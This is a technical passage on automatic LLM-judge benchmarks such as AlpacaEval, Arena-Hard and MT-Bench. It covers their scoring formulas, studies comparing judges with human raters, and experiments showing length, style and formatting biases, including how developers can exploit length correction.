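In the length term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across the instructions. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. It gives 0.76 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, but only 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer. This reflects an assumption that each further increase in length affects the judge less. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preferences for this model's answers.

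The instruction term accounts for the reference model being much better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. In this term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction *x*, and $\psi$ is how much a model's results depend on that difficulty.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the evaluated model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the total is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, and the raw win rate on such instructions would be logistic(0.36), or about 59%. Setting the length difference to zero leaves −0.4, so the length-controlled win rate is logistic(−0.4), or about 40%, and the model now loses to the reference model.

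| Length of the evaluated model's answer | Length term | Total | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | −0.76 | −1.16 | 24% | 40% |
| Equal | 0 | −0.40 | 40% | 40% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.76 | 0.36 | 59% | 40% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 0.96 | 0.56 | 64% | 40% |

For the full set, the software removes the length term, calculates the probability for each instruction and averages the results:

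$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

As with the raw score, a model's corrected score against itself is 50%, because both remaining terms are zero. Swapping the models reverses the sign of each term, and logistic(−*t*) = 1 − logistic(*t*), so the two win rates still add up to 100%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would generally break both properties.

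The software estimates each instruction's difficulty once, using all the models on the leaderboard. For each new model, it estimates only that model's $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ from its 805 preferences. Adding a model therefore does not change the other models' scores.

The fit also uses *regularisation*, a penalty on large coefficients, partly to avoid fitting noise. Dubois and colleagues added a further weak penalty on the length coefficient to stop developers from exploiting the correction. For example, a developer could cut a model's weak answers down to a few characters and leave its strong answers intact. The model would then lose mainly when its answers were very short, and the regression could attribute those losses to length. With the length difference set to zero, the formula would then predict wins. The penalty limits the length coefficient, so the regression attributes poor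 results to the model before attributing them to length. In the paper's test, this reduced the benefit of the trick but did not eliminate it.

The correction is also uncertain if a model's answers are always longer by nearly the same amount, because the tanh function is then close to 1 on every instruction. A model term of −0.4 with a length coefficient of 1 would predict the same preferences as a model term of 0.6 with a length coefficient of 0, but the length-controlled win rate would be 40% in the first case and 65% in the second. The judge's preferences don't show which is right, so the win rate depends on the penalty.

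The correction made a large difference on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length relative to the reference model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel's Mistral-based model (best of 16 answers) | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The GPT-4 version rose 20 places, while Snorkel's model fell from ahead of Claude 3 Opus to well behind it. The new ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's. But the correction assumes that the developer wants to compare answers at equal length, and like Chatbot Arena's style adjustment, it may take credit away from answers that are long because they are complete.

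### Arena-Hard: harder prompts and five verdicts

AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple, which can make it hard to tell strong models apart. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a harder set of 500 prompts, called Arena-Hard, in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, and grouped the rest into 4,000 topics.

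GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for problem-solving. Scores ranged from zero for "Yo, what up my brother" to seven for a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video. The team kept prompts with at least six qualities, discarded topics that averaged below five, and took two prompts from each of the 250 remaining topics. Selecting the prompts cost about $500. The seven qualities favour technical requests, as the team acknowledges, so Arena-Hard is more useful for evaluating a coding assistant than a companion app.

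The reference model is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two models' answers with it. It chooses one of five verdicts: the first answer is significantly or slightly better, the second is significantly or slightly better, or the two are about equal. A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model and costs about $20.

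Li and colleagues turn these judgments into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that Chatbot Arena applies to its votes. The software looks for the strengths $\xi$ that make the actual results most likely. In the simplest case, where each result $y_i$ is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a win, it maximises

$$\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\,\big]$$

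On Chatbot Arena, models meet many different opponents, and the Bradley–Terry model gives more credit for beating a strong one. In Arena-Hard, every model meets only the reference model. The best fit is then the strength that makes the predicted probability equal to the model's actual share of wins, *w*:

$$\xi_m - \xi_b = \ln\frac{w}{1 - w}$$

A model that wins 75% of its comparisons with the reference model has a Bradley–Terry strength of ln 3, or 1.10, relative to it. A model that wins 60% has a strength of 0.41. Plain win rates would put the two models in the same order. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that Bradley–Terry and win rates mostly produced the same rankings.

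Bradley–Terry can also predict the result of a comparison that nobody has run. The two models above differ by 0.69, so the first should beat the second about 67% of the time. Researchers can extend it with terms for style, much as AlpacaEval does for length. Li and colleagues add terms for length, headings, bold text and lists, each with one coefficient shared by all models.

Their length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, which they then normalise. Before normalisation, it is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's tanh feature would treat these differences as equal because both are 20 tokens, even though a reader is much more likely to notice the second.

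### MT-Bench: grades without a reference model

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which tests how a model handles a follow-up request. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do not test this. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. In one question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

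In the version that developers usually report, GPT-4 grades each answer out of ten without comparing it to a reference model's answer, and the tested model's score is the average of its 160 grades. The prompt for grading the second answer includes the whole conversation, because GPT-4 sometimes lost track of the earlier answer when the researchers split the turns into separate prompts.

In one test on math problems, GPT-4 as a judge accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. The number fell to 6 when it worked out its own answer before grading, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate prompt and then showed it that solution.

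Grades are convenient because a developer can score one model without needing answers from another. But they can miss small differences, since two answers might both get 8 out of 10 even though a judge would prefer one if it saw them side by side. Zheng and colleagues also expect grades to shift more than comparisons when the judge changes, because one judge may be stricter than another.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
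|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 805 single instructions | 500 harder prompts | 80 questions with two turns |
| Reference model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | None |
| Judge's output | Probability of preferring an answer | One of five verdicts | Grade out of ten |
| Judgments per model | 805 | 1,000 | 160 |
| Overall score | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate from Bradley–Terry | Average grade |

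### Why a fixed reference model saves money

One way to rank models without a reference model is to compare every model with every other. With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the judge compares each pair in both orders on *m* prompts, it makes *mn*(*n* − 1) judgments, as Gao and colleagues calculate. With a fixed reference model it makes only 2*mn*, so the number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of models rather than to its square.

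| Models (500 prompts, both orders) | Judgments for all pairs | Judgments with a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 190,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 4,950,000 | 100,000 |

The difference matters most when evaluating a new model. Comparing it with the reference model takes 1,000 judgments and costs $20 at Arena-Hard's original price, while comparing it with 100 existing models would take 100,000 judgments and cost about $2,000.

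The disadvantage is that two evaluated models never meet, and the one with the higher win rate might lose a direct comparison. Suppose the judge ranks three models' answers to three instructions as follows:

| Instruction | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | Reference |
| 2 | B | A | Reference |
| 3 | A | Reference | B |

Model A beats the reference model on all three instructions, while model B beats it on two. Yet B beats A on two of the three. A developer who wants to know which of two particular models is better should therefore compare them directly.

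### Choosing between two checkpoints

Teams often use these evaluations to compare *checkpoints*, which are saved versions of one model from different stages or variants of its training. Suppose a team runs AlpacaEval on two checkpoints and gets a win rate of 31% for the old one and 34% for the new one. For less than $20 and within a few minutes, the team has some evidence that the judge prefers the new checkpoint's answers overall.

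The strength of the evidence that the new checkpoint is better depends on how much the results vary between instructions. Both checkpoints answered the same instructions, so the team can subtract the old checkpoint's preference score from the new one's on each instruction and average the differences. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average is 0.4/√805, or 1.4 percentage points. A gain of 3 points is then about two standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

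The README reports that 150 instructions were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models, but many of those models differed greatly in quality. Checkpoints are often much closer in quality. Gao and colleagues found that agreement with human rankings drops sharply for models of similar quality.

The team could also use the old checkpoint as the reference model, since AlpacaEval's software accepts any set of reference answers. A win rate above 50% would then mean that the judge preferred the new checkpoint to the old one overall. This requires one more run, and the team couldn't compare the result with the public leaderboard.

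Neither result would show what had changed. If the new checkpoint gained 10 points on 600 instructions and lost 20 points on the other 205, its overall win rate would still rise by about 2.4 points, so the team might release a model that had become much worse at a quarter of the requests.

Zheng and colleagues trained several versions of Vicuna-7B from the same base model, including one on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a full set with 77 times as much text. GPT-4 gave these two almost the same MT-Bench scores, 5.95 and 6.00, but on MMLU's exam questions the first scored 37.3% and the second 47.1%. A team that looked only at the judge's scores would have concluded that the extra data made almost no difference.

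The team can learn more by reading individual results. AlpacaEval saves both answers and the judge's preference for every instruction, so a developer can start with the instructions where the new checkpoint's results dropped the most. For Arena-Hard, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page has results for 72 models on all 500 prompts, which can help show whether a prompt is hard for most models or only for this one.

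The reasons for a loss are harder to find. AlpacaEval's default judge writes no explanation. The README describes versions that do, but the example about state names suggests that their explanations can miss factual disagreements. Someone has to read the answers to find out whether the new checkpoint made more mistakes or only changed its style.

AlpacaEval's README recommends it for frequent checks during development but not for deciding whether to release a model. AlpacaEval doesn't measure whether a model gives harmful answers, and its judges may weigh style more than facts. A team could use it to discard weak checkpoints, then test the rest on tasks with answer keys, check their safety and have people evaluate them.

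## Studies that check scores against human judgement

An automatic score can agree with human judgement on which answer is better in each comparison, or on how models rank over hundreds of comparisons. An automatic judge may do well at one and badly at the other.

Suppose people prefer model P's answers to the reference model's on 60% of instructions, and model Q's on 55%. Judge A makes random mistakes on 35% of comparisons. Judge B makes no mistakes on P's comparisons but gets 10% of Q's wrong, always in Q's favour.

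| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's win rate | 60% | 53% | 60% |
| Q's win rate | 55% | 51.5% | 65% |

Judge A is wrong about a third of the time but still ranks P first, because random mistakes pull both win rates towards 50% without changing their order. Judge B is right far more often but ranks Q first. However, Judge A needs many instructions to rank the two reliably, because the gap between its win rates for P and Q is only 1.5 points, which chance could easily reverse on a test as long as AlpacaEval's.

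### Summaries and word overlap

Most of HELM's scenarios have short answers that a program can check against a key. Summaries are harder to score because ROUGE, the metric HELM uses, depends on the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and two good summaries may share few. Liang and colleagues also asked people to rate the models' summaries, and found that the automatic metrics largely failed to separate models that people could tell apart.

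In an example from *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), someone asks for a weekend activity and the reference answer is about sports. A reply that recommends dinner with friends will get a very low ROUGE score, however good the suggestion is.

This weakness also affects HELM's overall accuracy ranking. The mean win rate counts any difference in score as a full win, so on the two summarisation scenarios a model can gain or lose places because of differences in ROUGE that readers would not notice.

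### Rating open answers on several scales

*HELM Instruct* uses ratings instead of an answer key. Four models answered up to 100 instructions from each of seven sets, six of which also supply AlpacaEval's instructions. Raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness.

The human raters were two groups of paid workers, one from Amazon Mechanical Turk and one recruited by Scale AI. To join the first group, a worker had to come within one point of the researchers' ratings more than 85% of the time on a 17-example test. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 rated the same answers, including their own.

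The researchers measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. They calculated it first on single answers and then on each scenario's average ratings.

| Raters compared | Single answers | Scenario averages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Mechanical Turk workers | 0.66 | 0.85 |
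| GPT-4 and Scale workers | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Claude's correlations on single answers were lower, at 0.50 and 0.48. Zhang, Mai and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a decent substitute for human raters over hundreds of examples but less reliable on a single example. Their study covered only four models, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 would rank a large number of models correctly.

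A judge's scores can also correlate highly with people's scores even if the judge is stricter or more lenient. If a judge gave every answer exactly one point less than people did, the correlation would still be 1. Both model raters were harsher than people on conciseness. On understandability, they gave most answers full marks, so their scores barely distinguished the models being tested, while people gave lower scores more often.

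Part of the disagreement may come from differences in instructions. The human raters had detailed guidelines and graded examples, which the researchers left out of the models' prompts to save money. Giving a model judge the same guidance might improve agreement.

### AlpacaEval's match with people

AlpacaEval's developers checked their automated judges against about 20,000 human annotations. People's preferences varied more than the judges' did, which was also true on most of *HELM Instruct*'s scales. Both people and judges preferred long answers, so the developers did not correct for length at first. Dubois and colleagues later concluded that this was a mistake for a public leaderboard, because model builders could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

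"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tests its length correction by comparing AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models that appeared on both. The correction raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. If there are no ties, this means that a model's places in the two rankings typically differed (as a root mean square) by 3.8 before the correction and 2.2 after it.

The improvement could still be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues tested this by resampling their data and got a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also tried two simpler corrections. Dividing the win rate by a function of length gave a correlation of 0.96, and averaging separately over longer and shorter answers gave 0.95. They chose the version they published partly because of its correlation with Arena, so 0.98 may be slightly too high.

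The models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard also varied widely, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 50% by definition, while Baichuan-13B-Chat had 2.1% after the length correction.

### Which parts of a judged evaluation matter

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use different instructions, judging prompts and scoring methods, so comparing their published correlations cannot show which difference matters. Gao and colleagues changed these parts one at a time. They ranked 18 models with 12 judges and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's.

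The judge made the largest difference. These are the Spearman correlations for seven of the judges when each one compared every pair of models:

| Judge | AlpacaEval's instructions | Arena-Hard's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

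Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, nearly matched the best commercial judges. Qwen2.5 72B is about the same size but did far worse on AlpacaEval's instructions, so size is a poor guide to choosing a judge.

All 12 judges did better with Arena-Hard's prompts in this test. Gao and colleagues' results include exceptions to this pattern, although they write that it always holds. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B graded answers one at a time and the researchers turned the grades into wins and losses, its correlation was 0.88 on AlpacaEval's instructions and 0.72 on Arena-Hard's. Arena-Hard also has a built-in advantage in this comparison, because its prompts came from Chatbot Arena's visitors. Its higher correlations might be partly due to the similarity of the requests, and might not carry over to a developer whose users ask for different things.

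Asking the judge for finer verdicts usually made the ranking worse. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval's instructions, the correlation was 0.88 when the judge picked a winner and 0.66 when it chose one of five verdicts, as in Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard's own prompts, the correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.92. The researchers suggest that weaker judges struggle to follow the more complicated judging instructions.

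The way the software combines grades can matter just as much. Averaging Llama 3.1 70B's grades on AlpacaEval's instructions gave a correlation of only 0.56, but turning the same grades into wins and losses raised it to 0.88. Gao and colleagues found that smaller judges gave most answers very similar grades, so the models' averages were almost the same. Comparing two grades for the same instruction preserves small differences that are lost in the average. GPT-4o's grades did not have this problem, and their average gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.96 on the two sets.

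A fixed reference model, by contrast, reduced accuracy only slightly. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on Arena-Hard's prompts, the correlation was 0.94 when the judge compared all pairs of models and 0.93 when it compared each model only with GPT-4. For a fixed number of judgments, using more instructions gave better rankings than using more opponents per instruction. Both results support the basic design of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

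Gao and colleagues also tested whether a judge that agrees with people on single answers is a good choice for ranking models. Using human preferences from AlpacaFarm, they ordered the judges first by how often each one picked the same answer as a person, and then by how closely each one reproduced the ranking of models derived from those preferences. The two orders differed substantially, although both were based on the same answers and human preferences. A developer who wants to rank models should therefore test a judge on rankings.

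### Closely matched models

Gao and colleagues tested how well judges rank closely matched models by calculating Kendall's tau using only pairs with similar Arena ratings. They left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so that judges would not lose credit where people's votes did not show clearly which model was better.

Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge as the paired models became closer in rating. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval's instructions, tau dropped by 0.25 for pairs about 40 rating points apart, a gap at which the better model should win about 56% of the votes. Without ties, a fall in tau from 0.75 to 0.50, for example, would mean that the share of pairs the judge put in the right order fell from 87.5% to 75%.

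Lushtaku and colleagues found lower correlations with newer judges and stronger models. They selected the 20 models with the most comparisons in a set of 140,000 Arena votes, and 100 English instructions for each. They then had several judges choose between the same answers visitors had seen.

| Judge | Kappa with visitors | Spearman's rho | 95% interval for rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.92 |
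| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.87 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 to 0.80 |

The first five are general-purpose models given a judging prompt, while Skywork-Critic was trained specifically as a judge. The intervals are too wide to show which of the general-purpose models is best at ranking. AlpacaEval's and Arena-Hard's own judging prompts gave similar correlations, 0.73 and 0.75.

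Agreement on single answers was barely better than chance. A kappa of 0.17 means agreement in 58.5% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, if each answer wins half the time and there are no ties. The rankings still resembled the visitors' rankings because many of the mistakes cancelled out, as judge A's did in the example above.

The low kappas may partly reflect how unpredictable individual votes are, not just flaws in the judges. The researchers judged 200 French and English instructions themselves and got a kappa of only about 0.2. They write that the judges outperformed this figure, but the highest kappa in their English results is 0.17. Even so, if careful people reach only 0.2, a judge has little room to do better.

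Lushtaku and colleagues also used their default judge to estimate the models' Arena ratings. The estimates differed from the ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. A model with a real lead of 54 points over another should win about 58% of comparisons between the two, so errors of this size could easily reverse the order of neighbouring models.

### Why agreement is high in some studies and low in others

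Some of the highest agreement comes from exam questions. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on university exam questions in Chinese, with GPT-4o as the judge. Eighteen subject experts independently scored answers from 13 models over two rounds. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts reached a kappa of 0.907, and averaged 0.902 across the models in the first round and 0.893 in the second.

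Grading was easier for GPT-4o than for AlpacaEval's judge because GPT-4o's prompt included the correct answer. It gave 0 or 1 point to a wrong answer and 2 or 3 to a correct one, depending on the explanation, so it mostly had to check whether an answer meant the same thing as the correct one.

Even with the answer key, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged kappas of only 0.40 to 0.50 with the same experts. Both scored higher than GPT-4o on the exam, so a lack of subject knowledge is probably not the cause. They may have had different standards for a reasonable explanation. In a separate test on 1,300 answers, each gave a score within one point of GPT-4o's about 95% of the time or more. All three judges also ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.90.

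Comparing kappas across studies is risky because the questions, raters and scoring options all differ. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing only the criterion. Three people and five language models rated the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages on three criteria. Task quality covered requirements that a rater could verify. The researchers class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective.

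| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person agreement as a share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

The first three columns of figures show average correlations between pairs of raters. People agreed with each other less on the subjective criteria, but the judges' agreement with people fell much further. This is the best evidence here that a checkable standard helps, because the same people and judges rated the same answers on both kinds of criteria.

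Agreement among automated judges is not enough reason to trust their scores. On linguistic acceptability, two judges agreed with each other as much as two people did, but they agreed much less with people. The gap was wider in a second dataset, in which judges and people chose between answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, with a kappa of 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more judges brought the scores closer to the judges' shared view rather than to the human one.

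Lushtaku and colleagues found that the judges' agreement with people varied between languages too. For three of the languages they tested, it was too weak to rule out chance, and they left those languages out of their tool by default.

The same Indian-language study shows how a researcher can make a judge look better than it is. The average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to match. On task quality, the judges' correlation with people is 0.418 when measured against individual raters and 0.519 when measured against the average. The judges then appear to outperform humans, because two people correlate at only 0.474, but that figure compares individuals with each other rather than with an average. Mukherjee and colleagues made the comparison fair by holding out one person and comparing both that person and the judges with the average of the other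 two. On task quality, the typical judge then did slightly worse than the held-out person, although the best judge did slightly better. On the subjective criteria, even the best judge did clearly worse.

Marketing is harder still to judge, because there is no answer key and the models are very similar in quality. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 marketing and advertising professionals made 11,012 choices between pairs of ideas that 16 models had produced for 100 brands. The researchers then gave the same pairs to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using three judging prompts and showing each pair in both orders.

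The correlations with the professionals' rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, across the three judges, three prompts and three kinds of marketing task. With 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance. Bhat and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these judges to select or rank models for marketing tasks like these.

That advice is sensible, but the low correlations don't prove that judges cannot recognise creative ideas. The professionals preferred the best model to the worst in only about 61% of comparisons. That is a gap of about 78 points on Arena's scale, so all 16 models fit within a range where judges might struggle on any kind of task. The human ranking also varied by country. American professionals favoured OpenAI's o3, which Australian and British professionals ranked lower. The study does not report how closely two groups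 of professionals would agree on a ranking, so it is hard to know how much better a judge could have done.

A checkable standard, such as an answer key, helps a judge agree with people about individual answers. Large differences in quality between models help even an unreliable judge rank them correctly. AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 came without an answer key, but the models varied widely. When a developer compares two similar models on a subjective task, the judge has neither advantage.

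### Crowd preference as a yardstick

Three of the studies above (on AlpacaEval's length correction, the parts of a judged evaluation, and JudgeArena) use Chatbot Arena as the standard that judges should match. There is a good case for this with a general chat product, which has to please its users. Individual votes may be hard to reproduce, but the average of thousands can still be stable.

Gao and colleagues found that the judges that best matched Arena's ranking were mostly the same ones that best matched a ranking based on AlpacaFarm's human preferences, which covered different models and instructions. This is some further evidence that Arena's usefulness for choosing a judge does not depend entirely on its particular visitors.

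The main objection to checking judges against Arena is that style can sway visitors' votes. If style sways a judge in the same way, its correlation with Arena will rise and make it look more trustworthy than it is.

A single vote also combines different qualities. *HELM Instruct* gives an example of two answers about removing the smell from gym shoes. The first suggests washing the shoes or using a deodoriser, in two sentences, and the second is a long list of detailed steps. A reader in a hurry might prefer the first, and someone who has already tried washing the shoes might prefer the second. A vote doesn't record the reason for the choice, whereas separate ratings for completeness and conciseness would show what each answer does well.

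Votes also measure only how models compare with each other. When Zhang, Mai and colleagues wrote, GPT-4 had an Arena rating of 1162, higher than Vicuna-33B's. As they point out, a developer can't tell from this whether GPT-4 makes things up 1% of the time or 50%. A model can have the highest rating and still be too unreliable for a medical product.

Experts are better judges when a task has specialised standards, but they are expensive and may disagree with each other. Zhang, Shen and colleagues budgeted $10,000 for their human evaluations. They also measured something narrower than Arena does, because a correct exam answer may still be badly written or unhelpful to the person who asked.

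Crowd preference is therefore a reasonable standard for ranking general assistants, but a poor one for deciding whether a particular answer is true or whether a model is good enough for specialised work. For those decisions, a developer can collect a small set of ratings from suitable people. *HELM Instruct* paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.76 for two sets of ratings per answer, before platform charges. At that rate, 500 answers would cost about $380, though specialists would cost more. With two ratings per answer, the developer can measure how much less the judge agrees with the second person than the first person does.

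## Experiments that change the form of an answer or a prompt

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, but that alone does not prove that length sways them, because better models may also write more. An experiment can test this by changing only the length of an answer, so that any change in the score is due to length. This is hard to do with text, since a shorter answer usually omits something.

### Asking the same model for more or less detail

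Dubois and colleagues ran six models on AlpacaEval in three ways: normally, with an instruction to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates of four of them, in percent:

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: normal | Raw: concise | Length-controlled: detailed | Length-controlled: normal | Length-controlled: concise |
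|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points, although the model stayed the same. Length control, which estimates what the win rate would be if the compared answers were equally long, narrowed the range to about 10 points.

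The correction for length removed only some of the advantage of asking for more detail. When both models answered normally, Claude 2.1 was 4.9 points behind GPT-4 on the length-controlled score. When the researchers asked Claude 2.1 for more detail, it matched the score of GPT-4's normal answers. A developer could therefore still gain several points by adding one sentence to the prompt.

The 10 points that remain for GPT-4 Turbo could be leftover length bias or a fair penalty for omissions. The experiment can't separate the two because the added instruction changes both length and content.

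### Exploiting the length correction

A developer can also try to exploit the length correction by cutting a model's weak answers down to a few characters. When Dubois and colleagues did this with GPT-4, its raw win rate was 3.7%, about what one would expect when most answers are useless. Its length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty on the length coefficient and 12.2% with it.

One simpler correction, dividing the win rate by a function of length, limited the gain from this trick to 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the published method. Another, averaging separately over longer and shorter answers, allowed a gain of 40.8 points. The published method matched Chatbot Arena best but was not the most resistant to this trick. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) later reported that even a constant answer unrelated to the question could score highly.

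A well-chosen answer length is harder to spot than truncation. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. The original Llama model scored 22.9%, and the best setting put the new version about level with Mistral Medium. Six points is a large gain on that leaderboard, though the result comes from a single small model, and its shortest answers may have been worse.

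In one experiment, researchers added a word limit to each AlpacaEval instruction and counted any answer over the limit as a loss, because they argued that many requests don't make clear how long the answer should be. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version broke the limit 49.3% of the time. Llama 3 70B broke it 10.2% of the time and had a higher win rate than GPT-4o, 38.5% against 35.7%. This version of the test partly measures how well models follow word limits, so it would suit a developer whose product has little room for text.

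### Planting errors and changing the tone

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested whether judges' verdicts depend more on style than on facts. They took the Arena-Hard answers of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, made the same change to every answer, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
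| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, rude tone | 96% |

These losses are relative, so a model that started at 40% would fall to about 35% with the factual errors and to less than 2% with the sarcasm. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges penalize major factual errors fairly lightly and unconventional style very heavily.

The comparison is uneven. One original answer is a long plan for a chatbot that answers questions from files. The "wrong" version changes only one line, which now recommends formatting the data inconsistently so that it is easy to search. The sarcastic version has a jeer in almost every line, because the researchers had told the rewriting model to annoy the reader. Many people would also mark the sarcastic version down further. The judge was instructed to look for a friendly tone, so the sarcastic answers broke a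 stated rule.

The score for shortened answers fell by 63%, which is harder to justify because the same instructions listed conciseness as a virtue and included a rule against favouring longer answers. The shortened plan kept its main steps but lost some explanation, so part of the drop may be fair. Human ratings of the same altered answers would show how much of it is.

Embellishing an answer doesn't always raise its score. When Feuer and colleagues added genuine references to a model's answers, the score fell by almost half, and the judge's output often described the references as unnecessary.

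They also asked judges to grade each answer on five separate criteria before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, these were the correlations between a model's grade on each criterion and its overall score:

| Criterion | Pearson correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

Correctness also tracks the overall score closely, and the grades overlap, so this doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. A factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind several scores, found that correctness, completeness and style depended about equally on one shared factor in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. The judge may form a general impression of an answer and then give similar grades on all three. If so, a developer who asks a judge for a separate correctness grade will get much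 less independent information than they might expect.

### Tests with newer judges

GPT-4o mini is an old and small judge, and newer ones may behave differently. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. Another 50 pairs compared an answer with a padded version nearly three times as long. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other one.

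| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
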